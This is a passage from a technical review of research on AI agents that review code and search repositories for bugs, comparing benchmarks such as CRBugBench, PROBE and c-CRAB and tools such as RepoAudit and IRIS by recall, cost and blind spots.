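| Pull request that fixes a bug, compared with one that adds a feature | 0.521 | 34% |
| Bug that affects usability, compared with one that makes the program do the wrong thing | 0.454 | 31% |

Longer diffs give an agent more to examine, and mixed ones may require it to reason across several parts of the program. Yang and colleagues suspect that agents reviewing bug fixes focus more on whether the fix works than on what else it might break.

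Repository size had no significant effect. This is compatible with the result for visibility, because repository size measures how much code there is to search, not how far apart the relevant lines are. A huge repository can contain a bug whose two halves are in neighbouring functions. The open-source repositories averaged only about 3,000 source files, so the result for size may not apply to much larger ones.

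The model's visibility labels agreed only moderately well with human labels on a sample of 40 (κ = 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random labelling errors would normally make the effect look smaller than it is, but a systematic error could make it look larger. If the labelling model tended to call a bug visible whenever it was a type that models easily recognise, the result would be partly circular. The researchers present the odds ratios as associations and don't claim that visibility causes the difference.

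### The drop on company code

Recall was up to 25.5 percentage points lower on the company's repositories than on the open-source tasks. The company's repositories average more than 100,000 source files, and only 22.8% of their bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. Yang and colleagues calculated that this difference in visibility explains 20% of the gap in recall.

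A rough check gives a similar figure. If agents find diff-visible bugs about 22 points more often than other bugs, as in the 50% example, then lowering the share of diff-visible bugs by 23.3 points should lower recall by about 5 points, a fifth of 25.5.

Scattered logic does not explain the other 80%, so agents must also do worse on private code for other reasons. The company's code may depend more on specialist knowledge that is not written in any file. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects in training, perhaps including the later fixes, which would raise their scores on the public tasks.

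### No sign that people do better

The researchers took their hypothesis about visibility from studies of human reviewers, including the first Strathclyde experiment. They also tested whether the properties in the regression matter more for people or for agents. Compared with agents, people were better at catching maintainability problems (odds ratio 2.702) and worse at catching severe bugs (0.450) and reliability problems (0.591).

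The paper reports no such difference for visibility, so it shows neither that models are worse than people at finding non-local bugs nor that they are equally good. Its measure of human success is crude, since a reviewer counts as successful if the bug came from the first half of the benchmark and unsuccessful if it came from the second. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody found.

### Opening the defective file is not enough

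To find out where reviews go wrong, Yang and colleagues compared the files that six leading models opened and commented on with the file containing the known bug.

| Stage | Share of runs (%) | Lost at this stage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the file with the bug | 95.6 | 4.4 |
| Made a finding about that file | 80.2 | 15.4 |
| Identified the bug | 56.2 | 24.0 |

About 10% of misses came from not opening the file, 35% from opening it but making no finding about it, and 55% from making a finding that described a different problem. Claude Opus 5 did better at both later stages, commenting on the file in 91.9% of runs and identifying the bug in 75%. CRBugBench concludes that agents fail at diagnosis, not at retrieval (finding the right code to read).

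That conclusion is too strong for non-local bugs. The file with the bug is almost always one that the pull request changed, because the bug was either flagged in a reviewer's comment there or traced back to the pull request with `git blame`. An agent that works through the diff will usually open that file. In the account example, an agent could open `accounts/service.py`, comment that the function should handle a missing account, and never look at the permission lookup or the billing loop. The table would count this as a failure of diagnosis, even though the agent never retrieved the code it needed to diagnose the bug.

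Other research suggests that agents often fail to find related files. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, gave agents 287 tasks based on real development work. In 80 of them, the agent received a reviewer's comment and the file it referred to, and had to find the other files that the author changed in response. In the rest, it had to find the tests related to a change or the source of a failure. Across all three kinds of task, the agents opened none of the files they needed in 27–35% of cases, depending on the model and set-up.

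Those agents were older or smaller than Opus 5, and Qin and Xie acknowledge that their labels may omit some useful files. But the agents working from review comments had an advantage, because somebody had already told them what the problem was. A reviewer who doesn't yet suspect a problem has less reason to open a second file.

There is also good evidence that faulty reasoning causes many failures. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), which checks individual claims in the reasoning of agents that write code, cites earlier research in which failed runs often located the right files and most failures came from flawed reasoning or false premises. However, "the right files" in such research usually means the files that need editing, so an agent can find them and still overlook a file it only needed to read.

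*Coherence Collapse* (2026) uses a finer measure, dividing a coding agent's run into searching for files, reading functions and editing them, and comparing each stage with a reference fix. This would show whether an agent had opened a long file without reading the relevant function. But the reference fix for `deactivate_account` wouldn't include `permissions_for`, which doesn't need to change. To measure retrieval for non-local bugs, researchers would have to list the distant lines a reviewer needs to see, then check whether the agent had read them.

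### Taking the author's word for it

Yang and colleagues also read the records for 20 tasks on which the agents' results differed. Catching some of the missed bugs required knowledge of the whole repository or of how an outside library behaves. In a few other misses, the agents relied on a description or a line of code that was wrong.

In one case from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a change contained a faulty condition, but a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Every model approved the change, treating the author's stated intention as evidence that the code did what was intended.

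In Elasticsearch, a search engine, Opus 5 treated the defective line as correct and checked other parts of the same file against it. The subject in the Yale study who copied the counter from DELETE made a similar mistake, since he also took an existing line as proof of what the program needed.

These cases resemble the experiments in which misleading comments made models mispredict a program's output. They also suggest that agents can miss a bug even when the relevant code is visible. In the Selenium case, the faulty condition and the claim about it both seem to have been in the pull request, so a reviewer may not have needed to look elsewhere to notice the mismatch. But the 20 tasks were chosen because agents disagreed on them, so they can't show how often trusting such claims causes a miss.

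Running the code is one way to check such claims. Opus 5 spent 9.7% of its turns on this, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. While reviewing a change to yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code on nine of them. The code found the livestream's ID on only two. In GitExtensions, a program for working with Git repositories, Opus 5 installed the development tools and showed that the finished package lacked a required file.

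Other models missed these bugs, and both facts would have been hard to establish by reading the diff. But Opus 5 also worked for longer. Half of its runs lasted beyond turn 35, while half of GPT-5.6 Sol's ended by turn 17. The study can't separate the benefit of running code from the benefits of working longer or being a better model.

### More effort, longer lists and more reviewers

Giving a model more time to reason helped, but the highest setting added little. GPT-5.6 Luna's recall@5 rose from about 36% at the lowest reasoning setting to 55.9% at the second-highest and 57% at the highest, which cost 23 times as much as the lowest.

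For GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers compared several ways of spending more on each review.

| Set-up | Average recall@5 (%) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| One review, standard prompt | 57.3 | $1.77 |
| One review, prompt asking for comprehensive findings | 62.7 | $1.59 |
| Second agent improves the first review | 59.6 | $3.62 |
| Three reviews by the same model, combined | 60.8 | $6.31 |
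| Five reviews by the same model, combined | 62.0 | $9.77 |
| Three reviews by different models, combined | 59.8 | $6.24 |
| Main agent delegates questions to other agents | 58.5 | $6.44 |

Switching from the standard prompt to the comprehensive one worked slightly better than combining five reviews, at about a sixth of the price. The standard prompt tells the agent to report only important findings. With the comprehensive prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol reported more findings and still ranked the serious ones near the top. Claude Opus 4.8 improved even more, gaining 5.8 points while costing 10% more. The agents may have already noticed some of these bugs but left them out under the standard prompt. Claude Opus 5, which already writes long lists, did not improve within its top five findings.

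The combined reviews also help to distinguish blind spots from chance misses. If each review by GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 57.3% chance of finding any given bug, five reviews would together find about 99% of them. The combined reviews found 62.0%, or 65.0% if the top ten findings count. The agent that merged the reviews may have dropped some correct findings, and a few of the known bugs may be undetectable, but the gap is so large that most of the misses were probably not due to chance. The researchers don't say how many of these persistent misses were non-local bugs.

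Combining different models did not help more than repeating one model. One review each by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 59.8% together, compared with 60.8% for three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol. A mixed group should have the advantage if its models have very different blind spots, but this result is only weak evidence that they miss the same bugs, because the difference is a single point, two of the three models come from the same company, and GPT-5.5 is a slightly weaker reviewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. The mixed group also put the known bug first a little more often, in 39% of reviews compared with 37%.

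### Interface bugs in CR-Bench

Another benchmark, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), tested reviewers on bugs from open-source Python projects. Its first version, from March, described all of the reviewers as effective at finding interface, integration and system bugs, which arise where parts of a program work together. Such bugs sound like typical cases of scattered logic, so this finding seems to contradict the result about visibility.

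The second version of the benchmark, from November, includes figures for each kind of bug. Pereira and colleagues tested each model both with a single review of the diff and with a review that the model then repeatedly criticised and revised. These are the results with revision, averaged over three judging models.

| Share of known bugs found (%) | Structural bugs (144) | Interface, integration and system bugs (19) |
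|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.9 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.9 | 24.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.1 | 14.0 |

The models did about equally well on interface bugs and structural bugs, which are errors in a program's logic or flow. But there were only 19 interface bugs, so finding one more or one fewer changes the result for that group by about five percentage points. The November figures therefore don't suggest that models are especially good at interface bugs, and they don't rule out that models are considerably worse at them.

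The categories also describe a bug's cause, not how far apart the relevant lines are. If one pull request changes both a function and its caller, the diff can contain everything a reviewer needs to find a bug in how they interact. The benchmark favours such cases because it keeps only bugs whose fix traces back to a single pull request. The models in the table were given only the diff and the pull request's title and description, so they couldn't have checked any other file.

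Pereira and colleagues say they also removed bugs that require outside context, but the prompt they used may not have filtered them out. The prompt's test is whether the fix repairs faulty behaviour that a more careful review of an earlier change might have prevented. A bug like the one in `deactivate_account` would pass, so the benchmark may still contain non-local bugs that the models had no way to confirm. In the March version, the researchers attributed some of the missed bugs to a lack of information about the rest of the system.

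### Why top scores range from 32% to over 70%

The best tool on c-CRAB, a benchmark that uses human review comments as its answer key, scored slightly lower than the best reviewer on CR-Bench. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned 234 of these comments into automatic tests. A review tool comments on the pull request, then a separate coding agent revises the code following those comments. The tool gets credit only if the revised code passes the test.

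Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. Together, the four tools passed 41.5%. Humans score 100% by design, because the researchers kept a test only if the coding agent could pass it using the original human comment.

This standard is demanding because a tool can find the problem and still fail. In a change to PostHog, an analytics program, a human reviewer warned that a 200-character text field would run out of space and recommended a field type without a limit. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising it. The revised code failed because the test checked for the name of the type the human reviewer had recommended.

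Of the 234 tests, 192 inspect the text of the code in this way and 42 run it. Three of the four tools each passed 38.1% of the tests that run the code, and Devin passed 31.0%. Many of the human comments also concern design, documentation or maintainability rather than bugs. Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% of them useful, so a low score usually doesn't mean that the review was worthless.

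Some of the misses do involve knowledge of distant code. In one project, a reviewer asked the author to detect the Google Colab environment the same way the existing code did. To make that comment, a tool would have to find the existing code and recognise it as a convention. Developers repeat this kind of rule across a codebase, but breaking it doesn't necessarily cause a bug, and CRBugBench excludes comments about style.

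| Benchmark | Answer key | What counts as success | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-CRAB | Human review comments | Code revised with the tool's comments passes a test | 32.1 |
| CR-Bench, November version | Bugs fixed after the merge | Any comment identifies the bug | 33.7 |
| CRBugBench, found after merge | Bugs fixed after the merge | One of the top five findings identifies the bug | 64.2 |
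| CRBugBench, caught before merge | Bugs that human reviewers pointed out | One of the top five findings identifies the bug | 79.6 |

The results may also depend on how accurately bugs are linked to pull requests. One bug in CR-Bench could crash Django, a web framework, when a developer removed a database index. The benchmark links it to a pull request that, according to a model's review comment, used newer Python syntax throughout. That pull request may only have rewritten code near an existing bug, which would give a reviewer little reason to report it. Yang and colleagues used a model to look for wrong links, but Pereira and colleagues describe no equivalent check.

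GPT-5-mini was tested on both CR-Bench and CRBugBench, so the results can be roughly compared. The November version of CR-Bench contains only bugs that developers fixed after the merge, and GPT-5-mini with revision found 33.7% of them. As an agent with access to the repository, it found 33.4% of the bugs in the corresponding half of CRBugBench. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the projects, the set-ups and the number of comments that count all differ. But it suggests that much of the gap between one-third and 71.9% comes from stronger models and from including bugs that human reviewers had already caught.

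## Searching whole repositories for bugs: PROBE

In PROBE, which Paina and colleagues published in October 2026, an agent receives an entire repository and has to find the bugs in it. Unlike a pull request reviewer, the agent gets no hint about where to start looking. If the account service were in the benchmark, `deactivate_account`, the permission lookup and the billing loop would all be in the repository already, and nothing would mark any of them as new.

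### Eighteen months of fixes as an answer key

The researchers took 20 open-source repositories in Python, TypeScript and JavaScript as they stood on 1 January 2025. The repositories range from about 2,000 to about 123,000 lines. The researchers then collected the bugs that were in the code on that date and that maintainers had fixed by 1 July 2026.

A model went through 13,254 commits, picked 4,296 that corrected the program's behaviour, and split them into 4,763 candidate bugs. The researchers' software traced each candidate back to the January 2025 code and dropped those whose code didn't exist yet. An agent with access to the full history then checked whether each remaining bug was already present at that point. After duplicates were removed, 2,457 bugs remained.

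Unlike the tracing method behind half of CRBugBench's open-source tasks, this procedure can keep bugs that maintainers fixed only by adding code. PROBE treats the place where they added the code as the bug's location, and the bug report describes what is missing there. The billing bug could therefore be in the answer key if the maintainers had fixed it by adding a check to `charge_customers`.

The answer key contains errors. The researchers checked 100 of the bugs by hand and rejected 12. A model had rejected 17 of the same 100, but only six bugs were on both lists, so the researchers had no reliable way to remove the errors and kept the whole set.

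To score a finding, software compares it with every known bug in the repository on six measures, such as overlapping lines and similar descriptions. If a pair is similar enough on any measure, a language model decides whether fixing one bug would also fix the other. A finding about stale permissions wouldn't match a report about billing deactivated customers, because each problem needs its own fix. On pairs that experts had labelled, about 99% of the matches the model reported were correct, and it found about 98% of the true matches.

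### One session or 740

When the researchers simply asked an agent to audit a whole repository, it reported very little. Across all 20 repositories, Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86 findings and found 0.6% of the known bugs, while GPT-5.6 Luna reported 65 and found 0.9%. Even if each of Sonnet's findings had matched a different known bug, its recall would have been only 3.5%.

The few findings were relatively good, with 17% of Sonnet's and 32% of Luna's matching a known bug. The agents seem to have stopped after reporting a handful of their safest findings, although the prompt asked for complete results.

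Paina and colleagues therefore divided each repository among many sessions, which they call passes. Their software scores every source file:

s = 3c + 0.05l + 0.5n

Here c is the number of functions in other files that call the file's code or are called by it, l is the file's number of lines, and n is the number of functions it defines. One connection to a function in another file counts as much as 60 lines. Each of the highest-scoring files gets its own pass, and the software groups the rest by directory. The 20 repositories required 740 passes in total.

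In each pass, the agent receives the full text of its files, a description of the project and an excerpt from the call graph. The excerpt comes with snippets of functions in other files that call the code under review or are called by it. The agent can open any other file. Its instructions describe mismatches between a function and its caller as among the most valuable findings.

With this set-up, recall rose to 7.9% for Sonnet and 7.6% for Luna. Most of the gain came from dividing the work. When the researchers kept the 740 passes but gave the agents only a minimal prompt and a list of files, recall was 5.3% for Sonnet and 5.8% for Luna. The rest of the gain came from adding the description, the call graph and the longer instructions all at once, so the call graph's own contribution is unknown.

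This help is limited for logic like the account service's, because the three files are in different directories and would go to three different passes. The call graph wouldn't connect `deactivate_account` with `charge_customers` either, because neither calls the other.

### Low scores from mostly real bugs

The table shows six of the 14 combinations of model and reasoning setting that the researchers ran on all 20 repositories.

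| Model and reasoning setting | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8 | 6.7 | 8,285 | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 17.3 | 7.1 | 6,636 | $131 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, high | 15.9 | 4.8 | 8,372 | $164 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 15.2 | 8.1 | 5,019 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3,472 | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 7.6 | 7.0 | 2,774 | $15 |

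The best recall was 20.8% and the best precision 8.1%. Models that found more of the known bugs did so mainly by reporting more findings (the correlation between the number of findings and recall was 0.94), while precision hardly changed. To limit costs, the researchers ran Claude Opus 5 on only five repositories. It found 21.2% of the known bugs there, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at its medium setting.

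Most of the unmatched findings are still real bugs. A panel of models, instructed to demonstrate each bug by running code, confirmed about 85% of a sample. One of the researchers then graded 180 of these findings without knowing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed on 93% of the findings that both decided, and in the other nine cases the researcher rejected a finding that the panel had confirmed. The researcher reached a verdict on 137 findings and confirmed 75% of them, so the panel's 85% may be somewhat too high.

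Another benchmark, *Active-SWE* (2026), produced a similar mismatch. Human experts compared the valid bugs that agents found with the bugs on record. Only 10% of GPT-5.5's valid findings and 16% of GLM-5.2's matched a recorded bug, but 48% of Claude Opus 4.8's did.

Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least ten years. Some of these bugs may be too minor to fix, and others may have gone unnoticed. Two of the four researchers work at LogicStar, a company that markets its own bug finder as finding the bugs "that matter" (LogicStar, 2026). The company benefits from the result that ordinary agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix.

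### What agents report and what maintainers fix

The researchers had a model sort the maintainers' bugs and the agents' findings into 33 types by cause. These are the five types agents over-reported most, followed by the five they under-reported most.

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes (%) | Share of agents' findings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9 | 18.5 |
| Unhandled degenerate value, such as an empty list | 9.1 | 13.9 |
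| Incorrect text-matching pattern | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Missing reset of stored state | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Data read from the wrong source | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Missing branch for a supported input | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Missing entry in a dispatch or lookup table | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| Incorrect public type declaration | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Advertised feature that doesn't work | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Wrong entry in a dispatch or lookup table | 4.2 | 2.6 |

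A dispatch table lists which function handles which case. Suppose the account service also sends notifications:

```python
# notifications/send.py
SENDERS = {"email": send_email, "sms": send_sms}

# accounts/settings.py
CONTACT_OPTIONS = ["email", "sms", "push"]
```

Customers can choose push notifications, but `SENDERS` has no entry for them. If the program used a chain of `if` statements instead of a table, the same mistake would be a missing branch.

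A low share doesn't by itself mean that agents missed most bugs of that type. On average, a run produced 400 findings about missing branches, nearly as many as the 439 such bugs that maintainers fixed. The share is low because agents reported so many other problems. The evidence that agents missed most bugs is stronger for missing table entries, where a run produced only 38 findings on average, compared with 124 known bugs. Even if each finding had matched a different bug, the agents would have found less than a third of them.

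### Missing code that only another place reveals

The two most under-reported types are both omissions, which a reader can often recognise only by comparing two places. Every entry in `SENDERS` is correct, and a reader can see that one is missing only by comparing the table with the list in the settings file. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes a general argument about such cases. A reviewer could question a superfluous entry for fax because it would be there in the table, but has to think of "push" to notice that it is missing.

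Omission alone can't explain the pattern, because agents over-report two other kinds of missing code, one of which is the unhandled empty list. The difference may be whether the code in view shows that something is missing. Anyone who reads `total / len(orders)` can see that it fails when there are no orders. To notice what the billing loop is missing, a reader has to know that accounts can become inactive.

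Two smaller categories help test this idea. Agents under-report cases where a function fails to pass on information that another function needs (0.7% of their findings, compared with 2.0% of fixes), which is consistent with the idea. They over-report functions that alter shared data (2.6% compared with 1.1%). The harm from these occurs elsewhere, but the alteration is visible in the function, so an agent can flag it without knowing what other code uses the data.

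Models can struggle to spot omissions even when they have the original to compare against. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a diff from GitHub and a copy missing about a tenth of the changed lines, then asked which lines were missing. The best F1 score was 40%. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models tested this way scored at least 86%. However, the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in any program. The models tested are also old by now.

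Fu and colleagues suspect that attention is the cause, because a gap contains no token for the model to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 36% on average. Missing code was already a problem before language models. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of methods that use test runs to narrow down where a fault is, describes omissions as generally hard to locate. It cites a study in which omissions made up 30% of the real faults in a widely used collection.

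The link to scattered logic is an inference, because PROBE doesn't measure how far apart the pieces of evidence for a bug are. Such a link would be consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that agents detect bugs more easily when the bugs are visible in the diff. But some missing branches are probably obvious within one function, while a reviewer can recognise others only with knowledge from outside the repository.

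The mix of repositories may also distort the comparison. The SQL parser sqlglot supplied 512 of the 2,457 known bugs, or 21%. Judging by its recall and precision there, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 300 findings in sqlglot, only about 4% of its total. If a parser's bugs are often unsupported forms of SQL, part of the gap in missing branches reflects where the agents made their findings. The published shares pool all 20 repositories, so we can't use them to check this.

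### Bugs that turn up in use

Paina and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. They suspect that people find bugs when a program visibly fails or doesn't do what its documentation promises, while agents mostly inspect code. For example, a customer who chooses push notifications and never receives any can notice the bug without reading either of the two files involved.

The researchers also classified each bug by what it takes to trigger it. Maintainers' fixes more often concerned bugs that appear only in a particular environment (10.8%, compared with 4.7% of agents' findings) or that someone has to notice in the program's output (3.8%, compared with 0.7%). These differences only partly support their explanation, because three-quarters of the maintainers' bugs needed only a specific input, which an agent could have tried.

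The two explanations can both be true. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examined human code reviews of Chromium OS, an operating system. Reviewers were more likely to miss vulnerabilities when finding them required running the code or understanding a larger part of it.

A third possibility is that the agents couldn't tell what the program was supposed to support. Dong's study suggested that models may miss a defect because the specification doesn't define the correct behaviour. PROBE's agents also received a list of features that each project deliberately didn't support, which could have made them less likely to report a missing branch.

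To separate these explanations, researchers could record which lines a reader needs to see to recognise each omission and how users would encounter it. They could then compare recall for omissions a reader can recognise from one function with recall for those that also require reading a second file, using only bugs that are equally easy to trigger.

### Different runs, the same bugs

Even within a single type of bug, agents tend to report different bugs from the ones maintainers fixed. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and calculated a ratio for each type. For example, if one run reports 50% of the missing branches that another run reported, but only 8% of those that maintainers fixed, the ratio is 50 / 8, or about 6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the runs overlapped with each other only as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Across 28 types, the median was 6.3 and the lowest value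 was 2.9.

Some of this agreement may come from runs repeating the same false alarms, which increases their overlap with each other but not with the maintainers. The panel rejected about a tenth of the Luna findings it could decide, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of a sixfold difference.

Paina and colleagues modelled the runs by giving every possible finding its own probability of appearing. In their model, two runs are expected to share this many findings:

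α(1 − σ) / (1 + c)

Here α is the average number of findings in a run, and c and σ describe how unevenly the probabilities are spread. For Luna, α is 2,644, c is 0.254 and σ is 0.287, which gives about 1,500 shared findings, or 57% of a run. This matches the observed overlap. A simpler model in which every finding has the same probability fits very badly. Luna seems to report some findings almost every time and many others only occasionally.

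As in CRBugBench, repeated runs help less than they would if misses were random. A single run of Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of the known bugs on average. Five runs together found 26.7%, compared with the 58% expected if every bug had the same chance of being found in each run.

Other models also tended to find the same bugs as Luna. The researchers grouped the known bugs by how many of nine Luna runs had found them. Other models found 87% of the bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of those that none had. If the other models had found bugs of each type at random, at the same overall rate, they would have found between 12% and 17% of the bugs in every group.

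### What differing difficulty would produce

The same bugs escape both repeated runs and different models, which is evidence of a shared blind spot. If the models' blind spots were unrelated, Luna's failures would do little to predict what another model would find. But the models need not share any particular flaw in their reasoning, because the pattern could arise simply from some bugs being harder than others.

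In a hypothetical set of 100 bugs, ten are easy and 90 are hard. Every model has a 90% chance of finding each easy bug and a 5% chance of finding each hard one, and all runs are independent.

| Result of nine runs by one model | Expected number of bugs | Chance that another model finds each |
|---|---|---|
| All nine runs find the bug | About 4, practically all easy | 90% |
| No run finds the bug | About 57, practically all hard | 5% |

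These percentages are close to the 87% and 5% in PROBE, although the models in the example have nothing in common except which bugs are hard for them to find. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a related theory by Eckhardt and Lee argued that separately written programs can fail together because their programmers misread the same ambiguous specification in the same way. Whatever the cause, a reviewer model may find few of the bugs that the author model misses.

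The comparison with maintainers suggests that agents and people don't always find the same bugs hard. If they did, the agents' findings should overlap more with the maintainers' fixes. Agents also showed no clear preference for bugs that maintainers fixed early, although maintainers may fix a bug early because it is urgent rather than easy to find. The maintainers also had 18 months and user reports, while each agent had at most three hours per pass and no such reports.

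## Tracing data across functions for the reviewer: RepoAudit and IRIS

The agents in PROBE received an excerpt from the call graph, but they had to follow the connections themselves. Other systems use a program for part of that work. It traces where a value goes, like the tool Letovsky and Soloway wanted in 1986. Static analysers, which examine code without running it, have traced values for decades, but they find only the kinds of mistake that someone has specified, and many work only on code that compiles. RepoAudit and IRIS each use a language model to avoid one of these restrictions.

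### From a null value to a crash

Suppose the account service also contains these two functions:

```python
# accounts/lookup.py
def find_account(email):
    account = None
    if email in accounts_by_email:
        account = accounts_by_email[email]
    return account

# billing/receipts.py
def send_receipt(email, amount):
    account = find_account(email)
    send_mail(account.address, amount)
```

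If nobody has registered the email address, `find_account` returns `None`, Python's null value, and `send_receipt` crashes when it reads `account.address`. Each function looks reasonable alone, so a reviewer can find the bug only by following the `None` from its assignment to the return statement, then into the other file to the line that uses it.

The source is where such a value starts, and the sink is where it does harm. Each step between them is a data-flow fact, meaning that the value of a variable at one statement may affect another variable at a later statement. A chain of these facts is a bug only if the path is feasible, that is, if some input makes the program take it. If `send_receipt` called `find_account` only after checking that the address was in `accounts_by_email`, no input could make the `None` reach the crash.

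Real programs contain many such steps. In sofa-pbrpc, a C++ project of about 41,000 lines, the data dependency graph has 360,096 connections, compared with 6,196 in the call graph.

### RepoAudit: one function at a time

In *RepoAudit*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) first simply asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the five functions involved in a null-pointer bug in sofa-pbrpc. It reported that almost every pointer in them was null. The model had the right code and no unrelated files, so a better search wouldn't have helped.

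RepoAudit therefore asks the model about one function at a time and keeps track of the chain itself:

1. Simple pattern matchers list every possible source in the repository, such as each null value.
2. The model reads the function that contains a source. It picks out the lines that affect the value, works out the feasible paths and lists the data-flow facts on each.
3. RepoAudit stores the result in its memory.
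4. If the value leaves the function, RepoAudit uses the call graph to find the next function to read. If it doesn't leave, the search ends there.
5. If the value reaches a sink, RepoAudit joins the facts into a candidate bug report.
6. The model checks whether the conditions along the whole path contradict each other, and RepoAudit discards the report if they do.

For `find_account`, the memory would hold two paths:

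M(find_account, None) = { (p₁, {None → account, account → return}), (p₂, {None → account}) }

On p₁, the address is unknown and the function returns the `None`. On p₂, the function replaces it with a real account. The `None` leaves the function only on p₁, so RepoAudit looks up the callers and gives the model `send_receipt`, where the value reaches `account.address`. RepoAudit also reuses its memory when another search brings the same value into the same function. Without this reuse, costs were three to four times higher on average.

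Before RepoAudit stores a fact, a parser also checks that the two statements can run in the order given in the model's output. Removing both this check and the one in step 6 raised the number of false alarms from 11 to 38.

For memory leaks, RepoAudit reports a bug if a path ends before the allocated memory reaches a function that frees it. It can therefore detect a missing operation, provided it can identify which two operations belong together.

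Guo and colleagues tested RepoAudit on 15 C and C++ projects averaging 251,000 lines. They looked for null-pointer bugs, memory leaks and uses of memory that the program had already freed. RepoAudit found 40 real bugs, 21 of which crossed function boundaries, with a precision of 78%. Auditing a project took 0.44 hours and cost $2.54 on average. Infer, a static analyser from Meta, found seven real bugs and raised two false alarms, but it couldn't process seven of the projects.

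Earlier research had already reported 21 of the 40 bugs in the same projects. RepoAudit found all 21, but bugs that other tools have already found may be easier to trace than most. In nine more projects, it found 185 new bugs with a precision of 86%. More than 80% of the new bugs were in two projects, libuv and memcached, so the total may partly reflect a few mistakes repeated many times.

RepoAudit follows a value through at most four functions, so it can miss bugs that span more than four. The amount of computation it needs also depends on the number of sources, because each source starts a new search.

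### IRIS: a model tells the analyser what to look for

In IRIS, the model doesn't trace anything. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, left the tracing to GitHub's static analyser CodeQL and used the model to supply facts that CodeQL lacked. CodeQL treats a security flaw as a path from a source s, where untrusted data enters, to a sink t, where it could do harm:

s ∈ Sources, t ∈ Sinks, and no step on the path from s to t ∈ Sanitizers

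A sanitizer is code that makes the data safe. People have to write the lists of sources and sinks by hand, and CodeQL won't report paths to a dangerous function that isn't listed.

That happened with cron-utils, a Java library for handling schedules. Its `isValid` function accepts user-controlled text. If the text causes an error, the library copies it into an error message and passes the message to `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`, a function from another library. That function runs any expressions in the message, so an attacker could use it to delete files on the server. CodeQL missed the flaw because it lacked the necessary entries.

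IRIS works in four steps:

1. CodeQL lists the outside functions that the project calls and the project's own public functions.
2. The model labels the sources and sinks for one type of vulnerability.
3. CodeQL traces the paths between them.
4. The model reads the code along each path and discards the ones it considers harmless.

In cron-utils, CodeQL found eight paths with the new labels. The model discarded five and kept the real flaw among the other three.

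Li, Dutta and Naik tested IRIS on 120 Java projects, each with one known vulnerability.

| Type of vulnerability | Known | Found by CodeQL alone | Found by IRIS with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 55 | 22 | 31 |
| Operating system commands supplied by an attacker | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Attacker's script inserted into a web page | 31 | 4 | 13 |
| Attacker's code run by the program | 21 | 0 | 8 |
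| All | 120 | 27 | 55 |

The analyser needed both new lists. It found 36 vulnerabilities with only GPT-4's sources and 24 with only GPT-4's sinks. DeepSeekCoder 7B, a small model, found 52, almost as many as GPT-4, probably because CodeQL did the difficult tracing. But the small model was much worse at recognising false alarms.

On average, about 85% of the paths that IRIS reported in a project didn't match the known vulnerability, compared with 90% for CodeQL. Some of these were other real problems, and the researchers considered 27 of the 50 reports they read plausible. The count of 55 may be slightly generous because any path through code that the fix had changed counted as a detection, even if the path didn't explain the flaw.

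### General agents find more

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) independently tested RepoAudit and IRIS and found that both did much worse than ordinary coding agents. The table covers the types of vulnerability that the two systems support.

| Known vulnerabilities found | C and C++ (110) | Java (105) |
|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 2 | – |
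| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | – | 33 |
| CodeQL | 15 | 17 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 66 | 60 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 82 |

The vulnerabilities were already public, so the agents' models may have seen some of the fixes in training. But RepoAudit and Codex used the same model, so prior exposure can't easily explain the gap between them.

RepoAudit missed a memory leak in the Linux kernel, in a function that creates a message with `nlmsg_new` and, on one path, returns without freeing it. RepoAudit uses a short list of common allocation functions to decide where to start searching, and `nlmsg_new` isn't on the list, so it never started a search there. Codex and Claude Code also missed the leak. They searched a file of more than 17,000 lines for allocation functions but overlooked `nlmsg_new`.

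Li, Jiang and colleagues then gave four of the tools a list of each project's own functions for allocating and freeing memory.

| Leaks found, out of 50 | Without the list | With the list |
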